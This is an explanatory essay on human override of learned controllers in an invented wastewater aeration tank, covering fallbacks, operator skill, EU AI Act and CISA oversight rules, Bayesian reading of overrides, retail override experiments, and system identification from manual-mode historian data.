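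When an operator switches from automatic to manual, the manual setting usually starts from the controller's last output, so the valve stays where it was. That doesn't always keep the plant steady. If the operator takes over just after MPC has opened a valve wide for a planned ten minutes, the rest of the plan is discarded and the valve stays wide open until the operator moves it.

Learned controllers add two complications. If the policy uses its previous setpoint as an input, the software has to feed it the operator's setpoints during a takeover, or it will restart with an incorrect setpoint history. The policy's proposed setpoint may also be far from the operator's last one. If the operator has been holding 2.6 mg/L and the policy proposes 1.0, a limit of 0.2 mg/L per quarter-hour step spreads the change over eight steps, or two hours. For most of that time the plant receives a setpoint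 that neither the operator nor the policy chose, and the log should mark those steps.

A watchdog timer protects against a controller that stops communicating. The learned controller's program sends a changing number, often called a heartbeat, to the basic control system. If the number doesn't change for a set time, perhaps a minute, the lower loop falls back to a local setpoint. The timer doesn't detect bad decisions, because a program that keeps requesting 0.8 mg/L throughout the storm still sends a normal heartbeat. The heartbeat should come from the same calculation that produces the setpoint, because a separate routine can keep counting after the controller has crashed.

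To guard against bad decisions by the controller, CISA recommends thresholds at which the plant defaults to a non-AI system, and failsafe mechanisms that revert to traditional automation or manual control. Reverting to a simple loop leaves the operator less to do than reverting to manual, as Denver's oxygen controller illustrates, but the plant still has to choose the fallback setpoint in advance. If the controller fails during the storm, holding the last value, which seems the gentlest option, keeps the 0.8 mg/L setpoint that caused the trouble. A fixed setpoint of 2.0 mg/L wastes electricity in dry weather but gives operators hours to respond in wet weather. Engineers also have to keep the simple loop tuned and run it occasionally, because a fallback that nobody has used for two years may not work.

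### Whether manual running is safer

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's Texas City refinery were restarting a 170-foot distillation tower. The US Chemical Safety Board's investigation report, *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), describes what happened. The startup procedure called for the level controller to be in automatic, to drain liquid and hold the level near the bottom of the tower. The crew kept the outlet valve in manual and closed, and pumped liquid in for more than three hours. The level instrument, which covered only the lowest part of the tower, showed less than 10 feet and falling when the real level had passed 150 feet. A separate high-level alarm failed to sound.

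When the operator opened the outlet, the hot liquid leaving the tower passed through a heat exchanger and warmed the incoming feed. The contents boiled, swelled over the top and escaped, and the vapour ignited. The explosion killed 15 people and injured 180. The operator was right to drain the tower but did so hours too late, and doing it by hand set off the release. In automatic mode, the controller would probably have opened the valve early in the filling, while the instrument could still measure the level. The Board also found that one operator was running three units, that the crew had worked 12-hour shifts for weeks without a day off, and that no screen showed the flows into and out of the tower together.

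The Texas City accident shows that manual control is not safe in itself. Manual control has its own failure rate, and a takeover reduces risk only when that rate is lower than the controller's at that moment. The accident involved an ordinary control loop and startup, so it doesn't show how learned controllers fail.

Bainbridge argued that automation raises the level of skill operators need. Experienced operators bring a process to its target with a few well-judged moves, whereas inexperienced ones overcorrect and have to wait for each result. The skill fades without practice, so someone who has spent years monitoring a controller may be inexperienced again when they have to take over. They also take over because something has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, where operators rarely intervene, may need the greatest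 investment in operator training.

McCormick says from experience that the same is true of MPC, and that once it is out of service, operators "easily and quickly lose the feeling" of how far to move things. This is one integrator's opinion, without data, but experiments support parts of it. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying levels of automation. The pilots' ability to scan instruments and fly by hand was mostly intact, even when they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of position without a map display, deciding what came next and recognising failed instruments. If control rooms are similar, years of automation will weaken operators' ability to recognise a faulty ammonia probe more than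 their ability to enter a setpoint.

*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined the results of 18 experiments. More automation improved routine performance and reduced workload when it worked, but people did worse when it failed and they had to take over. The losses were most likely once the automation moved from analysing information to selecting actions. A controller that picks and applies the oxygen setpoint is well past that point. However, the experiments mostly measured performance within a session, so they are better evidence about operators losing track of the situation than about their skills decaying over years.

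The usual remedy is practice. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period each shift, or using a simulator where that isn't possible. In 2012, McCormick considered realistic simulators the best solution but too expensive for most users. CISA now recommends training staff to check an AI system's output against other evidence, including their own senses and independent sensors, and to know what to do when the output is invalid. Practice on the live tank uses some extra electricity and, like a takeover for probe cleaning, needs a label in the log.

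The hypothetical plant's operators now get plenty of practice because they run 80 of every 100 storm hours themselves. If a better controller cut that to 8, the plant would probably be safer in most storms, but its operators would be less prepared to take over when they had to.

### What current rules require

The European Union's AI Act contains the most explicit legal requirement for an override. Under *Article 14*, as reproduced by the European Commission with amendments to 27 July 2026, providers must build high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, spot anomalies, interpret its output correctly and remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. Overseers must also be able to decide not to use the system, to "disregard, override or reverse" its output, and to intervene or halt it in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.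 *Article 26*, also reproduced by the Commission, requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Together these articles address noticing, judgement, authority and the switch. Article 14 mentions a safe state but leaves the engineering to the provider. For the aeration tank, a literal stop would be dangerous if it also stopped the air, so the safe state is a working oxygen loop with a conservative setpoint. Neither article sets a minimum response time or requires practice in manual running, although a plant could interpret "effective" oversight and the duty to provide training as requiring both.

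These duties aren't in force yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, they start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include critical infrastructure, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by existing safety laws. A high-risk system already in service before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly after that date, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). For a controller that keeps learning, someone will have to decide when an update counts as a significant design change. Public authorities, which run many water works, have until 2 August 2030 to make older high-risk systems comply, according to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*.

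Many learned controllers may never come under Article 14, because they may not count as high-risk. The European Commission put draft guidelines out for consultation in 2026. According to McCann FitzGerald's summary, a system is high-risk under the infrastructure heading only if it is intended as a safety component, serves the operation of listed infrastructure such as water or electricity supply, and is used by a designated critical entity. The guidelines exclude systems that optimise performance, efficiency or cost without directly protecting anything. The Commission's draft examples treat a system that predicts sewage overflows affecting drinking water as a safety component. They exclude one that warns grid operators of coming outages, partly because it only informs the people who then act.

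On that reading, the tank's controller would probably be exempt, since its job is to balance electricity use against ammonia levels. The drafts classify systems by intended function, so a controller sold to save energy can be exempt even though a bad setpoint could cause the plant to breach its discharge permit. The tank's few trips wouldn't prevent such a breach.

CISA's voluntary guidance covers such a controller because it applies to machine learning in all operational technology, meaning the equipment that monitors and controls physical processes. It is also more specific about operations. Besides fallbacks and training, it recommends that plants document how to bypass or replace the AI system, include its failures in their safety and incident procedures, and log its decisions under an identity separate from any human user's. Where AI updates control logic, the guidance recommends safety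 thresholds or independent sensors that bring in a person.

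## How much one override says about the controller

When an operator switches off the tank's learned controller, engineers who later find the override in the historian will want to know whether the controller was doing something wrong. They can treat the override like a positive medical test. A fault makes an override more likely, but operators also override sound controllers and miss some faults. The probability that the controller was at fault therefore depends on how common faults are, as well as on how accurately operators identify them.

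### Hits, false alarms, misses and silence

The controller counts as at fault in any hour when leaving it on would do clearly worse than a competent operator's setpoint, and as sound in any other hour. An override is a hit if the controller was at fault and a false alarm if it was sound. Leaving the controller on is a miss if it was at fault and a correct silence if it was sound. A false alarm is not necessarily a mistake by the operator, since taking over to clean a probe counts as one if the controller was sound.

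Let $p$ be the share of hours in which the controller is at fault, $h$ the share of those hours in which the operator overrides, and $f$ the share of sound hours in which the operator overrides anyway. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a fault once an override has happened:

$$P(\text{fault}\mid\text{override})=\frac{h\,p}{h\,p+f\,(1-p)}$$

Suppose that in dry weather the tank's controller is at fault in 2% of hours, and that operators override in 80% of those and in 3.5% of the sound ones. That makes 5% of all dry hours, which matches the invented record. Over 10,000 dry hours the counts would be:

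| | Controller at fault | Controller sound | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator overrides | 160 hits | 343 false alarms | 503 |
| Operator leaves it on | 40 misses | 9,457 correct silences | 9,497 |
| All | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The controller is therefore faulty in 160 of the 503 overrides, or 32%. These operators catch four faults in five and rarely override a sound controller, but about two-thirds of their overrides are false alarms because sound hours outnumber faulty ones by 49 to 1. In an hour without an override, the chance of a fault drops from 2% to 0.4% (40 out of 9,497).

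The same rule is easier to use in odds. The odds of a fault start at 1 to 49, and an override multiplies them by $h/f$, which is about 23. A second override would multiply them by 23 again and raise the probability to 91%, but only if the same fault were present both times and the second operator had judged it independently. These conditions usually aren't both met. The second operator may have read the first one's note in the shift log, and the later hours of a long takeover may be in manual only because nobody has switched back. The table simplifies by treating every hour as a separate decision. On real data, an analyst should count each takeover once, at its start.

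### What moves the answer

| Change to the example | Chance of a fault after an override | Chance of a fault after silence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 0.4% |
| Faults in 0.5% of hours | 10% | 0.1% |
| Faults in 10% of hours | 72% | 2.3% |
| Operator looks at the loop half as often, so $h$ and $f$ both halve | 32% | 1.2% |
| Operator catches half as many faults but raises as many false alarms | 19% | 1.3% |
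| Maintenance log explains away 2 of the 3.5 points of false alarms | 52% | 0.4% |

The likelihood that an override is justified depends heavily on the fault rate, which falls as the controller improves. An override of a new, badly tuned controller is probably justified. If engineers then cut faults from 10% of hours to 0.5% and operators keep their habits, nine overrides in ten will be false alarms.

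An operator who is busy elsewhere half the time makes half as many correct overrides and half as many false alarms, so each override is exactly as strong evidence of a fault as before. The lack of an override becomes weaker evidence that the controller is working, because the chance of an undetected fault is three times as high. Overrides themselves become weaker evidence when real faults are hard to notice. If a good oxygen reading hides a slowly clogging diffuser, for example, the operator misses the fault but still reacts to harmless surprises.

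Matching overrides against the maintenance log, shown in the last row of the table, is the cheapest improvement available to most plants. It costs almost nothing, and in this example it raises the value of each remaining override from 32% to 52%.

All of this assumes that someone knows $p$, $h$ and $f$. The historian supplies only the total, 5% of hours overridden. That total fits a plant with faults in 0.5% of hours, of which the operators catch half, and there an override means a fault 5% of the time. It fits equally well with faults in 5% of hours, of which they catch 70%, and then the answer is 70%. The log does set one limit. Hits can't outnumber faults, so

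$$P(\text{fault}\mid\text{override})\le\frac{P(\text{fault})}{P(\text{override})}$$

and with faults in 2% of hours and overrides in 5%, even a perfect operator couldn't get above 40%. In storms, when operators override in 80% of hours, the ceiling is 37.5% if the controller is at fault in 30% of them. Operators who switch off in nearly every storm are telling the engineers about a habit more than about any particular hour.

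### Do people improve on the algorithms they override?

A firm can test whether overrides improve results by ignoring some of them at random and comparing the outcomes. There seems to be no published experiment of this kind from a process plant. Retailers have run several, which they can do safely because stocking the wrong product doesn't injure anyone.

These experiments test whether the person's decision beat the algorithm's, which requires both noticing the problem and responding well. This is slightly different from measuring $P(\text{fault}\mid\text{override})$, because an operator can be right that the controller is at fault and still enter a worse setpoint.

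*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports a trial at a car parts retailer. A software tool flagged parts for removal from particular stores, and merchants could overrule it and keep them. For each of about 4,400 parts, the retailer followed the tool in a random 15% of stores and the merchants in the rest. Overrides cut profit by 5.77% overall. They raised profit on parts whose sales were still growing but lowered it on mature and declining ones.

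A later experiment found the opposite average effect. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025) studied 24 merchants and 17,476 parts at a spare-parts chain, where merchants could change the demand forecast that an inventory algorithm used. Letting them do so raised profit by 4.92% over full automation. According to the paper's appendix, the tenth of parts with the highest margins supplied about two-thirds of the gain, while the changes lost money in three of the lower-margin tenths. The merchants' changes reduced the squared forecast error by 61% on growing parts and made almost no difference on established parts.

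In the first experiment the merchants replaced the decision, as in a takeover, while in the second they corrected an input and left the algorithm to make the decision, which is closer to giving a controller a new target. This may explain the different results, but the comparison isn't clean because the first experiment covered only parts that the tool recommended removing. In both experiments, people helped most with growing products, where sales history is short and a merchant is more likely to know something that the data don't contain.

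The largest trials come from Zalando, a European online fashion shop, where algorithms set discounts and category managers can override them. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two trials, both run without telling the managers. (Three of the four authors worked at Zalando.) The first lasted 15 days and covered about 33,000 products in 12 countries, all with overrides in the worse half according to a forecast of their effect on profit margin. Blocking those overrides raised profit by 237%, but that percentage is a poor guide to the money involved because the baseline profit was positive for some products and negative for others. The second trial lasted 13 days and covered 650,000 products in eight countries, and it included overrides with both good and bad forecasts. Among the products that managers had tried to reprice, blocking the overrides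 cut revenue by 38% and had no detectable effect on profit overall, although blocking those with the better forecasts reduced profit.

So Zalando could predict, to a useful degree, which overrides would turn out badly. It suspected they did so because managers chose one discount for every country, whereas the algorithm could set each country's separately. A plant might likewise score overrides with a process model and ask an engineer to review those with the lowest scores. It shouldn't block them automatically, because some would rest on information missing from the model.

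Demand forecasting has produced much more data, though without randomisation. Forecasters can manage without it because adjusting a forecast doesn't change what customers buy, so the original and adjusted forecasts can both be scored against the same outcome. A takeover changes the outcome, so that comparison isn't possible in a plant. In *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, Fildes and Goodwin (2007) examined more than 60,000 forecasts at four British-based companies, where staff adjusted 75% of them on average. At the three companies that weren't retailers, adjustments reduced the average percentage error by 3.6 points. Large adjustments tended to help, probably because people need a good reason to risk one, and small ones were mostly a waste of time. More than a third of the upward adjustments went in the wrong direction. In *Forecast value added in demand planning*, Fildes, Goodwin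 and De Baets (2025) pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that adjustments typically improved accuracy for only just over half of the products. They found only weak evidence that forecasters made good use of information the software lacked.

### Why extra information isn't enough

People who know something the algorithm doesn't can still make things worse, and Kesavan and colleagues show why with a little algebra. Let $\varepsilon$ be the algorithm's error and $\eta$ the change that a person makes. The new error is $\varepsilon+\eta$, and its variance is

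$$\sigma_\varepsilon^2+\sigma_\eta^2+2\,\mathrm{cov}(\varepsilon,\eta)$$

The change reduces the variance only if $\mathrm{cov}(\varepsilon,\eta)<-\tfrac12\sigma_\eta^2$, which means it must oppose the error strongly enough to remove more variance than its own noise adds. In their experiment, the merchants' changes added 2,361 units of variance and removed 4,130, a net reduction of 1,769. A single change reduces the error only if it goes in the right direction and is less than twice as large as the error. Suppose the tank needs an oxygen setpoint of 1.8 mg/L and the controller proposes 1.4. An operator who knows that rain is coming and enters 2.6 moves the setpoint in the right direction but doubles the error, from 0.4 to 0.8.

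People also seem to be bad at judging when to give their own information more weight. The *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, in the journal *Management Science*, summarises three experiments by Balakrishnan and colleagues on predicting demand. Participants tended to average their own prediction with the algorithm's, using the same weights every time. They therefore followed the algorithm too closely when they knew something valuable and not closely enough when they didn't. Telling them which inputs the algorithm used reduced the problem. Control rooms could easily do the same, for example by displaying a note that the controller doesn't use the rain forecast, so that operators know when to trust their own knowledge.

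The same introduction describes Wang and colleagues' field experiment on loan applications, in which people and algorithms working together did better than either alone in all four set-ups tested. The gain was larger when evaluators noticed inconsistencies in the algorithm's output and overruled it because of them. *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) reports a trial at Peru's environmental enforcement agency in which replacing managers' assignment of cases with an algorithm's reduced timely completion by 5 percentage points. Nobody could override the algorithm, so the trial shows only that the managers' discretion had value.

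It also matters who makes the override. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, estimate that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than a bail algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of their overrides were no better than random. A minority beat the algorithm. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, describes evidence from 62 judges which suggests that the better ones picked out more relevant signals from the additional information they had. Suppose the tank's operators all catch 80% of faults, but one overrides the controller in 1% of sound hours and another in 6%. An override by the first then means a fault 62% of the time, and one by the second 21%. Pooling the operators' overrides hides this difference, although a single operator may not make enough of them to estimate it.

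### From shops to control rooms

The retail results support giving more weight to an override when the operator probably knew something the controller didn't, such as a football match in retail or a pump that sounds wrong in a plant. They are much weaker evidence of how often plant operators are right. A category manager at Zalando normally reviews discounts once a week and picks the products to change. A plant operator may have 20 minutes to respond, can't choose which faults to face, and can be blamed for an explosion.

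Blame changes what an override means. If missing a fault costs $L$ and an unnecessary takeover costs $C$, taking over makes sense whenever the probability of a fault exceeds

$$\frac{C}{C+L}$$

When a miss is 20 times as bad for the operator as a needless takeover, that threshold is about 5%. An operator who acts on a 5% suspicion will justifiably raise many false alarms, so an engineer would be mistaken to read each one as a judgment that the controller was probably wrong. Fildes and Goodwin nearly made the same mistake with the retailer they studied. Its staff's upward adjustments seemed to double the forecast error, from 32% to 65%, until it emerged that the staff were often estimating how much stock would prevent a shortage, not the most likely demand.

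Managers who question every takeover have the opposite effect, making operators more likely to miss cases where they should take over. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics* reports that, in field data from a large retailer, overrides helped when historical data were limited or uncertainty was high, but could do harm when influenced by stakeholder pressure or misaligned incentives.

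Average profit is also a poor measure of a safeguard. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca) describes unsupervised pricing algorithms. One priced a textbook at $23 million, and another put thousands of products on sale for a penny, with losses of up to £100,000 for many small vendors. A two-week trial will probably contain no such event. Overrides in a plant are valuable largely because they prevent events that happen once in several years, which is also why no responsible plant manager would block them at random to measure their effect.

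Simulators avoid that danger, but most existing simulator studies address other questions. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) put licensed nuclear crews in a full-scale simulator to test whether more automation improves routine work but worsens performance when the automation fails. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) compared groups with and without AI suggestions in a simulated formaldehyde control room. Neither study measures how often people override a controller that is right. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* describes a closer model from medicine, a simulation in which clinicians treat patients with sepsis and some of the AI's recommendations are deliberately unsafe, to see whether the clinicians reject them.

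A plant version could add faults to some runs on a testbed like Ranjan and Kaisare's and count hits and false alarms directly. Measuring an 80% hit rate to within about 8 points takes roughly 100 faults, which at the tank's rate of 2% means 5,000 simulated hours. Researchers would therefore have to make faults far more common, but participants who expect a fault in every session will watch more closely than an operator on a quiet night shift. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advisers who use an algorithm, raises the same worry about field trials, since people may respond to an algorithm differently once its error rate changes.

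Plants can get part of the answer from their own records. If an engineer who can reconstruct the process reviews 100 randomly chosen overrides, the estimated share of hits will be accurate to within about 9 percentage points. Misses are much harder to find this way. If 0.4% of quiet hours contain a fault, a review of 100 quiet hours would probably find no faults.

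## What manual-mode data reveal about the plant

Engineers can learn a lot about the plant from the hours in manual mode that follow an override, though they may learn little from the override itself about whether the controller was at fault. Any controller that looks ahead depends on an estimate of how the plant responds, such as how far and how soon the oxygen level rises when the air valve opens by 10%. Fitting that estimate to data is called system identification.

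The simplest way to learn how a process responds to a valve is a step test, in which someone puts the loop in manual, moves the valve and records what happens. Controlguru, a process control tutorial site, notes that engineers can analyse such a test by hand, but that operations staff may be unwilling to open a loop just for a test. If an operator has already switched to manual and moved the valve for some other reason, the historian may contain a step test.

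### Why automatic data mislead

When the load on an aeration tank rises, oxygen falls and the controller opens the air valve. The record then shows high airflow together with low oxygen, and a naive analyst would conclude that air removes oxygen.

A little algebra shows how large the error is. Let $u$ be the valve position and $y$ the oxygen level, both measured as deviations from their averages, and let $v$ be the effect of everything else on the oxygen. Ignoring delays, $y=Gu+v$, where $G$ is the response the engineers want to know. The slope of a straight line fitted to the records is

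$$\hat G=\frac{\mathrm{cov}(y,u)}{\mathrm{var}(u)}=G+\frac{\mathrm{cov}(v,u)}{\mathrm{var}(u)}$$

If the valve moves for reasons unrelated to the disturbances, the last term is zero and the slope is right. But a proportional controller with a constant setpoint makes $u=-Fy$, where $F$ is its gain. Every point in the record then lies on the line $y=-u/F$, so $\hat G=-1/F$ however the tank responds. Suppose that opening the valve by one percentage point really adds 0.05 mg/L of oxygen, and that $F$ is 10% per mg/L. The fitted slope is then −0.1 mg/L per percentage point, which has the wrong sign and depends only on the controller's gain.

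Setpoint changes help because they move the valve independently of the disturbances. With setpoint variance $\sigma_r^2$ and disturbance variance $\sigma_v^2$, the slope becomes

$$\hat G=\frac{\sigma_r^2\,G+\sigma_v^2\,(-1/F)}{\sigma_r^2+\sigma_v^2}$$

which is a weighted average of the true response and the controller's. If the setpoint varies as much as the disturbances do, the estimate is −0.025, still with the wrong sign. If its standard deviation is three times theirs, the estimate is 0.035, which is 30% too low.

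Better methods can remove this bias. Enqvist explains in *Modeling and Learning for Dynamical Systems* that the prediction-error method, which fits a model to predict each reading from earlier readings and inputs, works however complex the feedback is. The data must be informative, and the model must be flexible enough to describe the disturbances as well as the plant. In Linköping University's *Computer Exercises in System Identification* (2023), students get 10,000 measurements from a loop whose true system is known. A model with the right plant structure but no disturbance model comes out very different from the true system, and adding a suitable disturbance model brings it very close. Spectral analysis, another common method, produces a false peak with a narrow uncertainty band, which makes the peak look reliable.

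No method can help if the data don't contain the answer. Shardt and Huang, in *Data Quality Assessment for System Identification*, prove this for a proportional controller with a constant setpoint and no extra delay in the plant. In the simplest case, the oxygen level follows

$$y_t=\beta y_{t-1}+\alpha u_{t-1}+e_t$$

where $e_t$ is a random disturbance. Substituting $u=-Fy$ gives $y_t=(\beta-\alpha F)\,y_{t-1}+e_t$, so the data determine only the combination $\beta-\alpha F$. With $F=10$, a tank with $\beta=0.90$ and $\alpha=0.005$ produces the same record as one with $\beta=0.95$ and $\alpha=0.010$, since both give 0.85. Yet the same valve movement eventually has four times as much effect in the second tank.

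A delay or a more complex controller can make it possible to recover a plant model from data recorded under automatic control. Shardt and Huang ran a heated tank with a 40-second delay under a PID controller at a constant temperature setpoint, and fitted models to data from four operating conditions. They describe the results as close to those of separate step tests. However, at one sample per second, the rate their record lengths imply, their published parameters give time constants 1.5 to 2.7 times as long as those from the step tests.

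### Searching three years of plant data

Bittencourt, Isaksson and colleagues (2015), in *An Algorithm for Finding Process Identification Intervals from Normal Operating Data*, search historian data for intervals worth analysing. They select periods when the loop is in manual and the operator moves the valve enough, or when the loop is in automatic and the setpoint changes enough. They skip automatic operation at a constant setpoint because, in their experience, it very rarely yields a useful model, even a simple one. Good control is part of the reason, because the model's bias shrinks when disturbances have more influence on the valve, and that requires letting the loop amplify disturbances it is supposed to suppress.

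The algorithm needs four stored variables per loop (setpoint, manipulated variable such as valve position, measurement and mode). The user must also specify whether the loop is integrating, like a tank level that keeps rising while inflow exceeds outflow. The algorithm scales the signals to their normal ranges and then runs five tests, starting with those that require the least computation.

1. Has the loop stayed in one mode long enough? In the trial this meant 40 samples, or ten minutes.
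2. Did the input take a step? The input is the valve in manual and the setpoint in automatic, and a step of 0.2% of the range is enough.
3. Did the measurement then vary noticeably?
4. Can the model's coefficients be told apart? The algorithm checks the condition number of a matrix built from the data. A badly conditioned matrix means that small errors in the data would cause large errors in the estimates, much as with the two indistinguishable tanks.
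5. Do past inputs improve the prediction of the measurement, compared with using past measurements alone? This is called a Granger causality test, and the trial required 99% statistical confidence.

For the last two tests, the algorithm fits a provisional model from Laguerre filters, which turn the input into a series of smoothed and progressively delayed copies. The fit gives each copy a weight, so nobody has to supply the plant's delay in advance. An interval that passes starts slightly before the step and ends when the mode changes or a test fails. The algorithm ranks intervals by the strength of the causality result, and an engineer chooses the final model.

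Bittencourt and colleagues searched 37 months of data from 195 control loops at a chemical plant owned by the Swedish company Perstorp. The search took 168 minutes on a desktop computer and kept about 1.45% of the approximately 1.15 billion samples.

| Loop type | Manual stretches scanned | Manual intervals found | Automatic stretches scanned | Automatic intervals found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density | 2,973 | 425 | 9,074 | 102 |
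| Flow | 34,177 | 460 | 79,334 | 39,141 |
| Level | 18,008 | 616 | 59,030 | 146 |
| Pressure | 6,286 | 312 | 15,846 | 47 |
| Temperature | 9,118 | 72 | 48,739 | 41 |

Flow loops are the exception because their setpoints changed often. In the other four types, 3.9% of manual stretches were usable, about 15 times the 0.25% of automatic ones. Across all loops, the search rejected three-quarters of the automatic stretches because the setpoint never took a significant step. Most manual stretches were unusable too, so a loop being in manual does not guarantee that the operator did anything informative.

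The algorithm found every interval in which Perstorp's control engineers were known to have run identification experiments, and the models from those intervals closely matched the ones the engineers had built at the time. The engineers ran all of these experiments in manual mode, which inflates the manual counts by an amount the paper doesn't give. The 15-to-1 ratio therefore probably overstates what ordinary takeovers contribute. No one checked how many of the other intervals would lead to a good model.

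The causality test can detect a common problem, which is output variation that the input didn't cause. In one temperature loop in manual mode, the operator barely changed the input while an outside disturbance moved the temperature a great deal. The data passed the tests for variation and conditioning, but the algorithm rejected the interval because past inputs didn't help predict the temperature.

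Shardt and Shah, in *Segmentation Methods for Model Identification from Historical Process Data*, found that an earlier version tended to cut the data into too many pieces and depended on well-chosen filter settings. They proposed merging neighbouring pieces that behave alike. Arengas and Kroll (2020), in *Data selection for system identification (DS4SID) from logged process records*, extended interval selection to processes with several inputs and tried it on a laboratory-scale plant. Shardt, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Data Quality Assessment for System Identification in the Age of Big Data*, described excessive splitting and the choice of thresholds as still open problems.

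In the invented tank, how useful a takeover is depends on which response the engineers want to learn. The learned controller sends the oxygen loop a new setpoint as often as every 15 minutes, so the loop resembles Perstorp's flow loops and its automatic data may be good enough. How ammonia responds to oxygen is harder to learn, because the controller chooses the oxygen setpoint in reaction to the ammonia and the inflow. When an operator types in 2.6 mg/L and leaves it there, the setpoint no longer depends on either. Bittencourt and colleagues note that nonlinear controllers can leave data informative even at a constant setpoint, and a learned policy is usually nonlinear, but their trial doesn't show how much this helps in practice.

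### Operators are feedback controllers too

Operators don't move valves at random. They open the air valve because oxygen is falling, just as the controller does, so $\mathrm{cov}(v,u)$ isn't zero in manual mode either. Suppose an operator opens the valve by 10 percentage points just as a rising load lowers oxygen by 0.3 mg/L. The extra air adds 0.5 mg/L, but the reading rises by only 0.2 mg/L, so the air appears to be 40% as effective as it really is.

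The objection is right about the bias but understates how much information manual-mode data contain. A proportional controller adjusts the valve at every step by a fixed rule, while an operator tends to make a few larger moves at irregular times and wait. These irregular moves make the plant's response easier to distinguish from the operator's habits. If operators react only to recorded measurements, a prediction-error model with a good description of the disturbances can account for the feedback, as it can for an automatic controller.

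Manual-mode data can mislead when operators act on information that isn't in the record. An operator who hears by phone that a storm has reached the upstream sewers may raise the oxygen setpoint half an hour before the load arrives. The historian then shows more oxygen followed by more ammonia, and nothing in the earlier readings explains the move. The more operators know from outside the record, the more misleading their moves are as experiments. In this respect, their moves can be less useful than the controller's, because the controller's inputs are known.

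Deliberate step tests give the cleanest manual data. The next best data come from moves whose timing is unrelated to the state of the process, such as a scheduled blower change, a period of manual practice, or a takeover so that a technician can work on an instrument (if the response being studied doesn't depend on that instrument). A move is more useful if the plant was steady beforehand, the step was large compared with the usual noise, and the operator then left the setting alone until the plant had responded. The first move of a takeover may meet these conditions, but the small corrections that follow usually don't. Steps in both directions also help, because a slow drift in load makes the response look too strong in one direction and too weak in the other.

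An analyst can check whether an operator's move was a reaction to plant conditions by looking at the hours before it. If inflow was already changing or oxygen was drifting, the move was probably a reaction.

By these standards, many of the tank's 45 dry-weather manual hours will be better experiments than its 80 storm hours. But a model built from dry-weather data may not hold in a storm, when the load is heavier and the bacteria respond differently. Engineers therefore still need the storm data, but should put wider error margins on estimates drawn from it.

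Siang and colleagues suggest watching how operators intervene when a product goes off specification, because their interventions can reveal important variables that the control scheme leaves out. If the tank's operators always change the return sludge flow as well as the oxygen setpoint in a storm, the learned controller may be missing an action that matters.

### Traps in the historian

Some plants don't record whether a controller was in manual or automatic mode. Bittencourt and colleagues say that an analyst can usually infer the mode from the behaviour of the setpoint and the manipulated variable. In manual, the valve typically stays still between jumps while the measurement varies, whereas in automatic it keeps making small adjustments. A valve stuck fully open under automatic control also stays still, so long stretches at either limit may not indicate manual mode.

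The recorded setpoint can mislead during manual running because it may stay at its last automatic value. If an oxygen loop's stored setpoint is 2.0 mg/L while an operator holds the valve by hand and the oxygen sits at 3.1, the record seems to show a persistent control error of 1.1. A model fitted with the setpoint as its input would learn that a setpoint of 2.0 produces 3.1. For manual hours, the input has to be the valve position, which the operator changed.

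Compression, mostly a problem in older records, distorts the data around steps because the historian stores a new value only when a signal has moved far enough. Suppose a valve stays at 60% from 02:00, the operator moves it to 70% at 03:00, and the historian stores only those two points. A query that draws a straight line between them returns 65% at 02:30, half an hour before the operator moved the valve, and the oxygen seems to respond far too late. Holding each value until the next one arrives avoids this for operator entries, but it can't restore small movements in the measurement that the historian never stored.

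The worst mistake is to discard manual data during cleaning. Someone studying normal operation might keep only the rows marked automatic. At Perstorp, that filter would have deleted every known identification experiment, and at the invented tank it would keep 95% of the dry hours but only 20% of the storm hours. Filters that don't use the mode can have a similar effect. Siang and colleagues warn that removing all values below a threshold to exclude shutdowns also removes process upsets at other times. They add that discarding values more than three standard deviations from the mean may work badly in a plant with several operating modes.

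It is safer to keep every row and label it with the mode, the reason for the takeover if known, and the quality of each measurement. An engineer fitting a plant model can then select the informative manual steps, and one studying routine operation can exclude them. The automatic-only filter would give both only 20 storm hours. Those hours are also a biased sample for judging the controller, because operators chose to leave it on during them.

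## What manual-mode data hide about the controller

Suppose the engineers want to know what the tank would cost to run if the learned controller were always on. The historian has the controller's results for 875 hours but only the operators' results for the other 125, and those hours weren't a random sample. Three problems make the cost hard to estimate, and fixing one may not fix the others.

Censoring occurs because, once an operator takes over, nobody can observe what the controller would have done with the tank that night. Selection bias arises because operators take over more often in some conditions than in others, so dry weather is overrepresented in the automatic hours. Confounding arises when operators act on something that affects the cost but isn't in the historian, such as a call from the field.

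Let $c_t^C$ be the cost the controller would incur in hour $t$. This cost is censored because the record contains it only when $m_t=0$. If the probability that $m_t=0$ depends on the recorded state $s_t$, there is selection. If that probability also depends on unrecorded knowledge $z_t$ that helps predict $c_t^C$ even when $s_t$ is known, there is confounding. All three distort the estimate of the controller's performance, whereas the feedback bias in plant models distorts the estimated effect of a valve.

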